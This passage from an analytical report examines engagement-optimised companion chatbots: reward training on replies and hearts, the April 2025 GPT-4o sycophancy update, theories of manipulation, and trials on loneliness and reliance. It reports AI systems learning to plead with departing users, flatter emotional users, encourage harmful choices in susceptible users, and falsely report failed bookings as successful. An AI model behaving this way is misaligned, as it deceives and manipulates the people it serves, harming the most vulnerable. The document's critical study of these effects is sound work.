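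### How a chatbot can learn to cling

Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, has published an unusually clear description of how such training works. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted a chatbot that people would keep talking to. Paying people to rate its replies was slow and expensive, so they used the behaviour of the app's users instead. In the simplest version, every reply gets a label:

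y = 1 if the user sends another message, and 0 if not

A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the label. Its score for a possible reply is the estimated chance that the user will write back:

score = P(y = 1, given the reply and the conversation so far)

Here is what could happen to a goodbye under this system:

1. A user writes that she is going to bed. The chatbot sometimes says goodnight and sometimes begs her to stay, perhaps because Chai had first trained it on novels, in which people do beg.
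2. After "goodnight", most users leave, and the reply gets a 0. After a plea, more of them write back, if only to apologise, and the reply gets a 1.
3. The reward model learns to score pleas above goodnights.
4. The next time someone says goodbye, the chatbot drafts four replies and the app sends the one with the highest score.
5. The company compares users of this version with users of the old one. Conversations have become longer, so it keeps the new version and trains on the new conversations.

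The plea is hypothetical, and retraining on new conversations was still only a plan in 2023, but Chai did everything else described here. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves, but the label is the same whether a reply is delighted, polite or angry. In the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, most people who wrote back after one of the tactics were repeating that they had to go. Chai's rule would count each of those replies as a success.

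Even so, Chai had the lowest rate of goodbye tactics among the five apps that used them in the 2025 audit. The company may have changed its methods by then, but rewarding replies doesn't always lead to frequent use of these tactics.

Training on a different signal can produce the opposite habit. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's assistant to earn more of the heart reactions that users can add to a reply. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to end chats, which nobody at Meta had asked for either. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not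 said they were leaving.

Product tests can have the same effect without any training. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes software that compares several designs on real users and automatically adopts the one that performs best. That design may be a dark pattern that nobody at the company has looked at.

Some of the clinging also comes from prompts that users write. On many platforms, a written prompt defines the character that the model plays. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register et al., 2026) discusses a 28-year-old woman known as Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo and asked him to be "dominant, possessive, and protective". If Leo objects when she logs off, the model is following her instructions. Someone who picks a stranger's character from a list has given no such instructions and may not know what the prompt contains.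 A platform that lists its most-used characters first also selects for whatever keeps people chatting, much as Chai's reward model does.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions of flattery by chatbots, found that some users called the flattery a side effect of training and others called it a business decision. It can be both, because a company that decides to reward return visits in training has made a business decision, even if it doesn't know which replies will bring users back.

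### Models that learn whom to flatter

Lonelier users may find a chatbot's pleas harder to resist than average users do, and an experiment has shown that training on approval can teach a model to treat the two differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. The background descriptions of this 2% made them sound gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

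The model learned to encourage the 2% while still giving the others good advice. This strategy maximises approval, because each group gets the responses it rewards. The result held even when the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the problem, because the model behaved well with almost everyone.

Attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little to reduce it, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations helped more but sometimes backfired. In another setting, a booking assistant had learned to claim falsely that a failed booking had gone through. With the filter in place, it stopped lying but began talking customers out of the trip.

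Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it often justified deceiving people for their supposed benefit. That looks like intent, but the researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply.

The earlier work used small models and imaginary users, but later work is closer to real products. Han and colleagues trained models on real people's reactions and tested those models on real people. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to sound warmer had error rates about 8 percentage points higher on ordinary questions and 11 points higher when the user had stated a belief. A company that trains a model only to be warmer could therefore also make it more flattering.

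*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested models on posts from two Reddit forums and found that they flattered people more when the context was emotional. The paper describes this as a system "strategically" adjusting to the user's feelings to keep the user engaged. The finding does not show a strategy, because a model that had only learned that upset people like agreement would produce the same result. Either way, upset people would get more flattery. The evidence that models single out the most susceptible individuals comes mainly from simulations.

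### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o that flattered users, fed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes the result. The April update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on its own, including better use of memory, more recent data and a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not publish how it weighted the signals, so outsiders cannot work out how much the user ratings contributed.

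The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and released the update, a decision it now says "was the wrong call". On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

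Journalists give a less innocent account. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the new version won its user test because people came back more often, and daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but the Times reported that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In the investigation itself, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that in March the company's leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

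Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI destabilised some users "inadvertently". Nobody seems to have set out to build a chatbot that flatters users, but people disagree about how much the company knew when it released one.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Users cannot tell from the chat alone whether anyone intended a chatbot's behavior. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion called Day and gave it goals for its conversations. For a month, 22 adults talked to it without knowing about the goals. Some felt "pushed" when Day kept asking about their feelings, and one said that it had "a mind of its own". Here the researchers had set the goals, but a chatbot that had picked up the same persistence from training might have felt just as purposeful.

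Some definitions of manipulation require intent. Susser and colleagues require that the manipulator act intentionally, and on Noggle's account the manipulator tries to lead someone astray. If the chatbot has no intentions and nobody at the company planned the plea, then on these accounts nobody has manipulated the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that strict requirements of this kind face a difficulty, because small children can be manipulative before they are capable of very complicated intentions.

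Marcia Baron's requirement is weaker. She thinks manipulators need only aim to get someone to do what they want and be reckless about how they do it, and they need not be aware that they are doing this. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who showers inattentive relatives with extravagant gifts. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and that seems to be the point of them, although Joan has no conscious wish to cause guilt. Someone who thinks manipulation must be conscious can deny that Joan is manipulative, but many readers will recognise this kind of manipulation from their own families.

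Klenk's indifference account does not require a manipulator to have a mind. In its 2024 version, the plea is manipulative if its function is to prolong the chat rather than to show the user a reason for staying, even if software selected it. Klenk worries that all chatbot output might then count as manipulative, which would make the word useless. As a possible test, he suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons. With that aim, it would presumably have just said "goodnight" to a user going to bed, so the plea fails the test. The test is harder to apply to a warm tone, which might have been much the same under either aim.

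*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* starts from the person influenced. If Iago had been a robot, Othello's jealousy would have been just as baseless and would have come about in the same way, so Othello would have been just as manipulated. On this account, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice, however small, explains it in the right way. Other philosophers look for a compromise. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors suggest that technology manipulates only in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence.

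In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a companion app discovers that the chatbot answers one in five goodbyes with a plea to stay, and that those sessions last longer. Nobody had asked for the pleas. Her managers read her memo about this and change nothing. The table shows whether each position counts this case as manipulation.

| Position | Before anyone notices | After the managers leave it in place |
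|---|---|---|
| Intention is necessary | No | Yes, if they keep the plea for the longer sessions; no, if they merely neglect it |
| Aim plus recklessness is enough (Baron) | Yes, if it was reckless to release the chatbot unchecked | Yes: they want longer sessions and disregard how they get them |
| Unconscious aims can suffice (Manne) | Perhaps, if the company's targets reward clinging | Probably, even if the managers sincerely deny it |
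| Indifference is enough (Klenk) | Yes, if the system selected the plea because it works | Yes |
| Intention is unnecessary | Yes, if the false plea wrongs the user and explains why she stays | Yes, on the same condition |
| Machines manipulate only in a looser sense (Pepp, Nyholm) | Only in the looser sense | The managers may now manipulate in the full sense, through the chatbot |

Manne's position is the hardest to apply because a company has no unconscious mind, but it can have aims that nobody admits to. For example, it may promise on its website to care for users' wellbeing while paying its staff bonuses for return visits.

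After the memo, every position allows that the company may be manipulating people. The managers' best remaining defence is that they foresaw the effect without wanting it. One way to check this is to ask what they would have done about a fault that cost them money. When Han and colleagues noticed that their model said goodbye too often, they counted the goodbyes and treated the problem as a limit on how hard they could train for hearts. If a company quickly fixes a chatbot that ends conversations too early but never fixes one that pleads with users to stay, it is keeping the plea because it makes money.

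The user going to bed may not care which account is right, since she loses half an hour of sleep either way. The memo matters far more to the question of whether anyone is to blame than to the separate question of whether she was manipulated.

### Novels, games and chatbots

After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported suicides among young men who had identified with its hero. Voinea and colleagues use the novel to ask what the makers of a fiction owe to its audience. They apply a modest standard: people are responsible for a harm, even if they did not intend it, when a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce it.

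Goethe controlled every word of the book, but he could not watch people read it and could change it only by publishing a new edition. The makers of an online game have less control over what happens in it, because players make choices, but they can see those choices and respond. Riot Games, for example, monitors *League of Legends* for abusive behaviour and intervenes automatically. A chatbot company has the least control over content, since every user helps to write the story, but it can monitor individual conversations and change the product for everyone at any time. When Replika's chatbots were sexually harassing users, the company cut back their erotic role-play.

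Voinea and colleagues conclude that a chatbot company bears more responsibility for the words its product uses, even though it has less control over them, because it can see more and can act after release. It can predict that some users will grow attached, though not which ones. It can also expect a line such as "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday" to bring people back more often.

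They also argue that companies deliberately blur the line between fiction and reality, for example by making the app look like an ordinary messaging service. They infer this intent from commercial incentives, which are weaker evidence than a company document would be. But their main argument doesn't depend on intent, since foresight and control would be enough to make a company responsible without it.

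A prudent company can also foresee more now than it could in 2023. Perhaps nobody at Chai had considered then how its label would affect goodbyes. But *Position* (2026), which argues for models that serve people's wellbeing, describes flattery as a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) makes the same point about attachment and expects companies to dismiss the results as edge cases or user failures. A company that trains on replies or return visits today has had ample warning, even if it has never examined its own data.

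A rule that blamed companies only for what they knew would reward those that avoided checking how their chatbots behave. Checking can intrude on users' privacy, since these conversations are among the most private that people have. But a company can have software count the pleas to stay in its chatbot's replies to goodbyes, so no employee has to read what users wrote.

### How much a company can control

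Companies can reply that they may know about a behaviour without being able to stop it. After the April 2025 update, experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery had no easy fix and that removing it would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Filtering out one behaviour may also lead to another, as with the booking assistant that stopped lying and began discouraging customers. Pleas can be worded in endless ways, so no list of banned phrases will catch them all. And sometimes a chatbot should try to keep someone talking, such as when a user's goodbye sounds like a suicide note.

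All this makes it unreasonable to blame a company for every stray plea, but it does little to excuse a high rate. Flourish used no tactics in response to 200 goodbyes, so by a common rule of thumb its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. A companion app built on a language model therefore need not answer more than half of all goodbyes with a tactic, as PolyBuzz did.

Some remedies are simple. A company that trains on whether users write back could leave out every reply that follows a goodbye, so that pleas no longer earn a reward. It could also give the signal less weight. When Han and colleagues gave hearts a third of the weight, the repetitive goodbyes disappeared, though the gain in hearts fell from 28% to about 10%. The model might still learn to hook people before they say goodbye, so the company would have to keep measuring after the fix. OpenAI promised similar checks after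 its rollback, saying it would test for sycophancy before each launch and let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests looked good.

Voinea and colleagues think that if a companion app keeps causing grave and foreseeable harms despite serious efforts to prevent them, the most responsible choice may be to restrict it or take it off the market. An app's plea to keep talking at bedtime rarely does such grave harm, and a company that cannot train the app to stop has a milder option. It can have the app recognise a goodbye and reply with a fixed goodnight message, unless the user's message suggests that they are in danger.

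## When daily reliance helps and when it harms

Even a chatbot that always says goodnight politely may have users who return every evening for years. How often they return does not show whether the habit harms them. People also depend every day on glasses, insulin or a spouse, and that dependence is not usually considered harmful.

### A friend, a diary and a medicine

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to live, and the main danger of depending on it is that the supply might stop. Some people who take sleeping pills need more of them over time and sleep worse when they stop, and the pills may hide a problem that needs treatment. So knowing that someone takes a drug every day isn't enough to tell whether the reliance is harmful. We would also have to know what the drug does to the underlying condition and what would happen without it.

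If evening chats with a chatbot restore a lonely man's confidence, he may see more of other people. But if they only ease his loneliness, he may keep putting off the phone call to his brother.

Someone can complain about the same colleague for a year in a diary, as they can to a chatbot, without trying anyone's patience. But a diary cannot reply, so it cannot flatter them, and no company earns money when they write another page. Unlike a diary, a chatbot can also change personality overnight, as GPT-4o's supporters found.

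A friend answers, and sometimes disagrees or is too tired to talk. Friends also want comfort in return, and giving it does a person good. They introduce people to other friends. Relying on a friend can go wrong, for example if the friend is possessive, but most of us would blame the possessiveness rather than the daily phone call.

A companion app is always available, like a diary, and replies somewhat like a friend. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) compares these apps with objects, celebrities, pets and people, and thinks their unusual mix of qualities makes people attach to them especially strongly. In one study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they had. Replika users also expected to mourn losing their companion more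 than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

Some of this attachment may transfer to another product. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of companion apps talk to a plain chatbot once a week. From the third week, the users began to see it much as they saw their own companion. A user who loses one chatbot may therefore be able to replace it. That makes losing access less of a risk, but it doesn't show whether relying on a chatbot does the user any good.

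### Signs of overreliance in real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens a person's autonomy. They do not try to say how much emotional support from an AI is too much, so by their definition a person could chat with one every night for ten years without being overreliant.

To see how often such patterns occur, they analysed chats that Replika and Character.AI users had donated after a survey by Hwang and colleagues. They left out transcripts that were purely role-play, because a character's declaration of love is weak evidence of its author's feelings, leaving 114 conversations from 110 adults. Three to five researchers read each conversation and checked it for 14 behaviours associated with overreliance and 35 kinds of harm that might come from the relationship with the chatbot.

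At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Five conversations accounted for 61% of the messages that showed these behaviours. The researchers found observable harm in 12 conversations, or 10.5%.

The first figure does not show that 63% of these users relied on their chatbot too much. The behaviour shared by the most users was treating the chatbot as a companion with experiences of its own, such as by asking about its "life as a spy". The behaviour that occurred most often was telling it about one's private life. Neither is compulsive or exclusive, and Nguyen and colleagues state that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm.

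Behaviours closer to their definition were rarer. In 13 conversations, users let the chatbot judge emotionally important matters, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship problem. Five conversations contained claims that the chatbot alone could meet the user's needs, and five contained statements that the user did not need to talk to anyone else. Only one showed compulsive return. Compulsion is hard to detect in these transcripts, though, because half of the users whose files had timestamps donated a history covering no more than a few hours.

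The harm figure also needs careful reading. In one of the 12 cases, a man told his Replika that his wife had cheated on him and was furious when it replied by asking his name. The reply was bad, but it had little to do with overreliance on the app. The scheme also counts "dependency" as a harm, and it was the harm that most often accompanied emotional dependence, so part of the link between overreliance and harm comes from the definitions. On the other hand, the count would miss a user who neglected her friends unless she mentioned it to the chatbot. The figures describe how such reliance appears in conversation, but they don't measure whether the chatbot left anyone worse off.

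### Why surveys of lonely users mislead

Lonely people have more reason to start using chatbots for company, so comparing users with non-users can be a very misleading way to judge whether daily reliance helps or harms.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely adults and one in ten of the others use a companion app, which has no effect on anyone.

| | Use the app | Do not use it |
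|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 100 | 100 |
| Not lonely | 80 | 720 |
| Share who are lonely | 56% | 12% |

A survey would find that loneliness was more than four times as common among users as among non-users. That result could make even a helpful app look harmful. If the app cured 20 of its 100 lonely users, 44% of users would still be lonely, and the survey's main finding would be much the same.

Surveying the same people again a year later helps show whether chatbot use makes people lonelier, but another event can still cause both. Someone whose marriage breaks down in March, for example, may be lonelier and talking to a chatbot more by June. Randomly assigning who uses the chatbot is the reliable remedy, because the groups then differ at the start only by chance.

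### What happens when researchers hand out chatbots

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence of a benefit in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They measured people's loneliness before and after a single session of talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. The companion relieved loneliness about as well as the person did, and better than the videos. People had expected less relief than they got. In another experiment, the companion's advantage over less sympathetic chatbots came mainly from making people feel heard, and less from its conversational skill.

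Participants who are asked how lonely they are immediately before and after a chat may guess the answer the researchers hope for. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another version that asked only afterwards, and the benefit remained. In a separate experiment the companion went on relieving loneliness for a week, but De Freitas later noted that the benefit did not build up from one session to the next. This is the more serious limitation, because the companion helped each time without treating the cause of the loneliness. The human in the first experiment was also a stranger, so matching one conversation with that person does not show that the app helps as much as a friend would.

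De Freitas describes two other trials with contrasting results. In one, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks had better wellbeing than students without it and felt more connected to their university. In the other, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen fellow participant. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.

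In the largest trial of daily use, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user nearly 28.

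Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and so did the time people spent socialising. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so either change might have been due to the season rather than the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot for similar amounts of time, those who spoke with it were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. This was true even of the engaging voice, which counts against the idea that a more expressive chatbot must create more dependence. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could choose their topics, but slightly less dependent.

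However, the comparison of voice and text is flawed because Fang and colleagues compared people with similar amounts of use, which partly undid their random assignment. The engaging voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so someone who talks to a text chatbot for ten minutes may be a different sort of person from someone who talks to the engaging voice for that long. The advantages of voice also faded among heavy users.

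The trial is best known for another result, that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it by the end. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so it has the same problem as the imaginary town. A participant who had a miserable month may have talked more because of it. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) also point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the associations were small.

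Guingrich and Graziano's own trial had the comparison group that the MIT–OpenAI trial lacked. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by the third week. The questions did not specify human company, so participants may have wanted more time with people or with Replika.

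Four weeks after the trial, 62% of follow-up survey respondents in the word-game group were still playing, while 22% of those in the Replika group were still chatting. This suggests that Wordle was more habit-forming than Replika. Few people would call a Wordle habit harmful, which is another reason not to treat daily use as a sign of harm. We can learn little from this result about people who seek out a companion themselves, because these participants were paid to try one. The researchers had also asked them not to tell it anything sensitive, which would make it harder to form a bond.

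With 155 people in two equal groups, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another), but it will often miss smaller differences. "No overall effect" therefore rules out a large change in the average person's social life over three weeks, but not a small one.

### What happens when people stop

Researchers found a small effect when they took AI away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on another device.

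Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That would move a person from the middle past about 4% of the others, so few people would notice it in themselves. The two-week group also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely by 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change.

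Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for getting things done rather than for comfort, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations were relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant replaces small encounters, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Nearly 8% of the two-week group wrote that they had turned to people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others mentioned having more free time or paying more attention in conversation, so the loss of small encounters is probably only part of the explanation.

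Participants knew which group they were in, and anyone who expected a break from AI to be good for them might have rated their social life more generously. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the most attached. More of the one-day group dropped out before the end, and about a fifth of the two-week group who finished had broken the rules at least once. These violations would normally make the measured effect too small. The result is credible evidence that using an assistant a lot does modest harm on average, but it can't predict whether a widower who gave up his evening conversation would go out to see people or sit in silence.

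Much of the disagreement between these trials may be due to differences in what the chatbot replaces. In the loneliness experiment, the chatbot did well compared with watching YouTube or doing nothing for 15 minutes. It did worse compared with a human texting partner, and people who had been asking ChatGPT instead of their families benefited slightly from stopping. Talking to an app at midnight takes little away from a person with nobody to call, but it takes more from someone who would otherwise have called her sister, even if the two conversations are equally soothing.

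### Following users for a year

None of these trials lasted as long as a typical friendship with Replika might. The longer studies follow people who chose how much to use the chatbots, so they are weaker evidence about cause and effect.

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to do so later, and more of them had come to use chatbots for companionship. Heavy use at the start had no reliable direct link with later wellbeing. But people who were still heavy users at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

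Zhang and colleagues estimate the size of this indirect link by multiplying its two parts. For intensity of use, in standard deviations:

(use to time with people) × (time with people to wellbeing) = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would score about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower on wellbeing by this route. Even if the chatbot caused the whole difference, the effect would be tiny for the average user.

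Chatbot use may not have caused people to withdraw or feel worse. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so the causation could run the other way. A person who becomes depressed may withdraw from friends and then spend the evenings on Character.AI. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. The heaviest users were less likely to return, and unhappy users were more likely to. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this, but such corrections cannot fully make up for the missing data. The study's explanation, "displacement", is a reasonable hypothesis, and the trial in which people gave up ChatGPT makes it more plausible, but this survey does not establish it.

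In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) studied what comes before a loss of control over AI use. They followed up with 114 adults who had explained a year earlier why they used AI. They defined problematic use as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. It was uncommon. The average score was 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint.

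People with stronger motives of any kind for using AI scored higher on problematic use a year later. Those who gave any social reason, or said they used AI to escape their problems, scored about half a point higher than those who did not. What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22%.

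That comparison probably overstates the role of emotional use. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they cannot say which came first. On the scale they adapted, turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety also counts as one sign of a problem, so a person who does that will tend to score higher on both measures, whether or not any harm follows. The sample was small and at low risk, and the researchers had no earlier measure of problematic use for comparison.

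Two other results from this group are more reassuring. Loneliness at the start did not predict problematic use a year later, although the two were correlated when measured at the same time. An earlier experiment, in 2024, had randomly assigned some of these people to five weeks of daily social and emotional conversations with AI, while the others carried on as usual. A year later, the groups did not differ reliably in problematic use or dependence, so encouraging people to have these conversations for five weeks had apparently not started a lasting habit.

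Surveys and trials of ordinary people will always contain few severe cases, so researchers have looked for them elsewhere. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive use. Some people could not stop acting out stories, some were attached to a companion, and others kept asking a chatbot one question after another. These users described how their use conflicted with the rest of their lives and how they relapsed after trying to quit, which are standard signs of behavioural addiction.

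Shen and colleagues searched for posts by people who already thought they had a problem, so the posts show that such cases exist but not how common they are. Critics of the term "addiction" say there is too little evidence that chatbot use seriously impairs people's lives. A few hundred posts are not enough to resolve that dispute, but someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app has a problem, whether or not it should be called addiction.

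Large benefits to a few people can also fail to show up in an average. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Nobody can check what would have happened without the app, but anyone writing a rule simply to reduce daily use would have to consider these users.

### Comfort and caregiving

Nguyen and colleagues describe a user who told her companion, Alaric, that it had saved her life. Alaric had also encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. Later, after it expressed support and admiration for her, she said she felt guilty for not making enough time for it. The comfort may have helped her a great deal, but the guilt had no obvious benefit.

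De Freitas proposes a way to separate the two. Psychologists who study attachment distinguish the motive to seek comfort when distressed from the motive to comfort someone else in distress. A companion that listens kindly appeals to the first motive, while one that says it is lonely appeals to both. Leaving then means losing a source of comfort and seeming to abandon someone in need.

He thinks companies should keep the features that comfort users, such as constant availability, validation and sympathetic replies. He thinks they should remove simulated distress when a user says goodbye, appeals to guilt and pretended physical restraint. He also objects to sudden personality changes and erratic responses in a crisis, because they make a source of comfort unreliable. He suggests an auditor could ask which motive a feature appeals to, and whether it supports users or makes it harder for them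 to leave.

The proposal fits the five design features well. The chatbot asks for care through the goodbye plea, the "I miss you" notification and the claim to need the user. It offers comfort through a warm tone, and it asks nothing for itself in the nine o'clock check-in. The test is also easier to apply than most definitions of manipulation, since an auditor can see whether a chatbot claims to be sad without knowing what its designers intended.

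But the evidence for the mechanism is still thin. De Freitas predicts that people who feel responsible for a chatbot will have less care left for other people, and that pleas will work better on users who are already attached, but these predictions still need testing. In his earlier goodbye experiments, guilt did not explain why people stayed, although they had talked with the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

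The distinction between comfort and caregiving also misclassifies some chatbot behavior. The hook that worked best in those experiments appeals to curiosity and involves no caregiving. Validation is on the list of features to keep, but a chatbot that validates everything its user says is flattering him. Comfort can also make it harder to leave. Shen and colleagues quote a Character.AI message warning people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". The message reminded them of what they would miss, without claiming that anyone needed them.

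Caring for something imaginary can also be harmless, as when children feed virtual pets. De Freitas's second test, whether a feature supports the user or makes it harder to leave, works better for these cases than the first.

### What harm can and cannot show

Evidence about wellbeing cannot by itself settle whether a feature manipulates people, because harm and manipulation can occur separately. Each of the four combinations is possible:

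| | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | A nightly plea that costs a tired user half an hour's sleep | A helpful assistant whose user gradually stops asking friends for advice |
| **Harmless** | A plea that keeps a user for 26 seconds and has no other effect | The nine o'clock check-in |

The plea in the goodbye experiments was probably too brief to harm anyone, but it was still a false appeal to people's kindness. The people who gave up ChatGPT illustrate the reverse, possible harm without manipulation. If the assistant had been making them slightly lonelier, it seems to have done so largely by being useful. Someone who asks it for a recipe instead of calling an aunt gets an honest answer, and need not have been tricked or pressured into asking. A company that learns of such an effect may have a duty to reduce it, for instance by suggesting that users ask someone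 they know. That would be a duty to prevent harm, and it would apply even if the product had no manipulative features.

Harm still matters to the case against a manipulative feature because it affects how serious the wrong is. It also weakens the defence that the company is giving people what they want, since few people would want to be lonelier if they thought about it.

The loneliness experiments do not show that a companion's design is innocent, though companies sometimes argue this from a product's benefits. People felt better because the companion made them feel heard, and it can do that without objecting when they leave. None of the trials described here compared the same companion with and without a goodbye plea and then measured people's wellbeing, nor did the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, which varied the chatbot's warmth. A company could run that comparison by switching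 the plea off for a random half of its users for three months and asking everyone about their sleep and their friends. If the two groups did equally well, the company could say that the plea did no measurable harm, but it would still have to explain why the chatbot pleaded with people to stay.

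## Consent when users know it is a machine

A company can defend its chatbot's pleas, whether or not they did any harm, by arguing that its customers are adults who know they are talking to software and chose it. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* describes the law in similar terms. If a companion app discloses at sign-up that it is artificial and works as advertised, the law imposes few restrictions on it beyond the usual protections against undue pressure.

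Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. A punch in a boxing ring is not an assault because the boxers have agreed to it, but they have not agreed to be punched in the car park afterwards. The company's defence therefore depends on what its users agreed to and how they came to agree.

### What a patient's consent requires

Medical ethics has the most developed rules on consent. Besides being capable of deciding, a patient or research volunteer must meet four conditions:

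- They have the relevant information, including the main risks.
- They understand it.
- They agree voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation.
- They can withdraw later without a penalty.

These conditions are a good way to find where a user's consent to a companion app might fail. Applying them as strictly as a hospital does before surgery would be unreasonable, since we don't require formal consent for products such as novels.

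New users normally learn that the companion is an AI and what it costs, but they are much less likely to learn how the company selects its replies. Someone could know that Chai's characters were software without knowing that the app sent whichever draft reply was most likely to make them write back. How the app selects replies matters more to the decision to use it, just as a patient would rather know that the doctor earns a commission on a pill than that a machine made it.

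According to a 2006 summary of the philosopher Onora O'Neill's essay *Between Consenting Adults*, consent is "opaque" and may miss the morally important parts of a plan. People agree to things under a particular description. A user may have agreed to "a friend who is always there" without ever agreeing to "a program that tries to stop me leaving", although both describe the same app.

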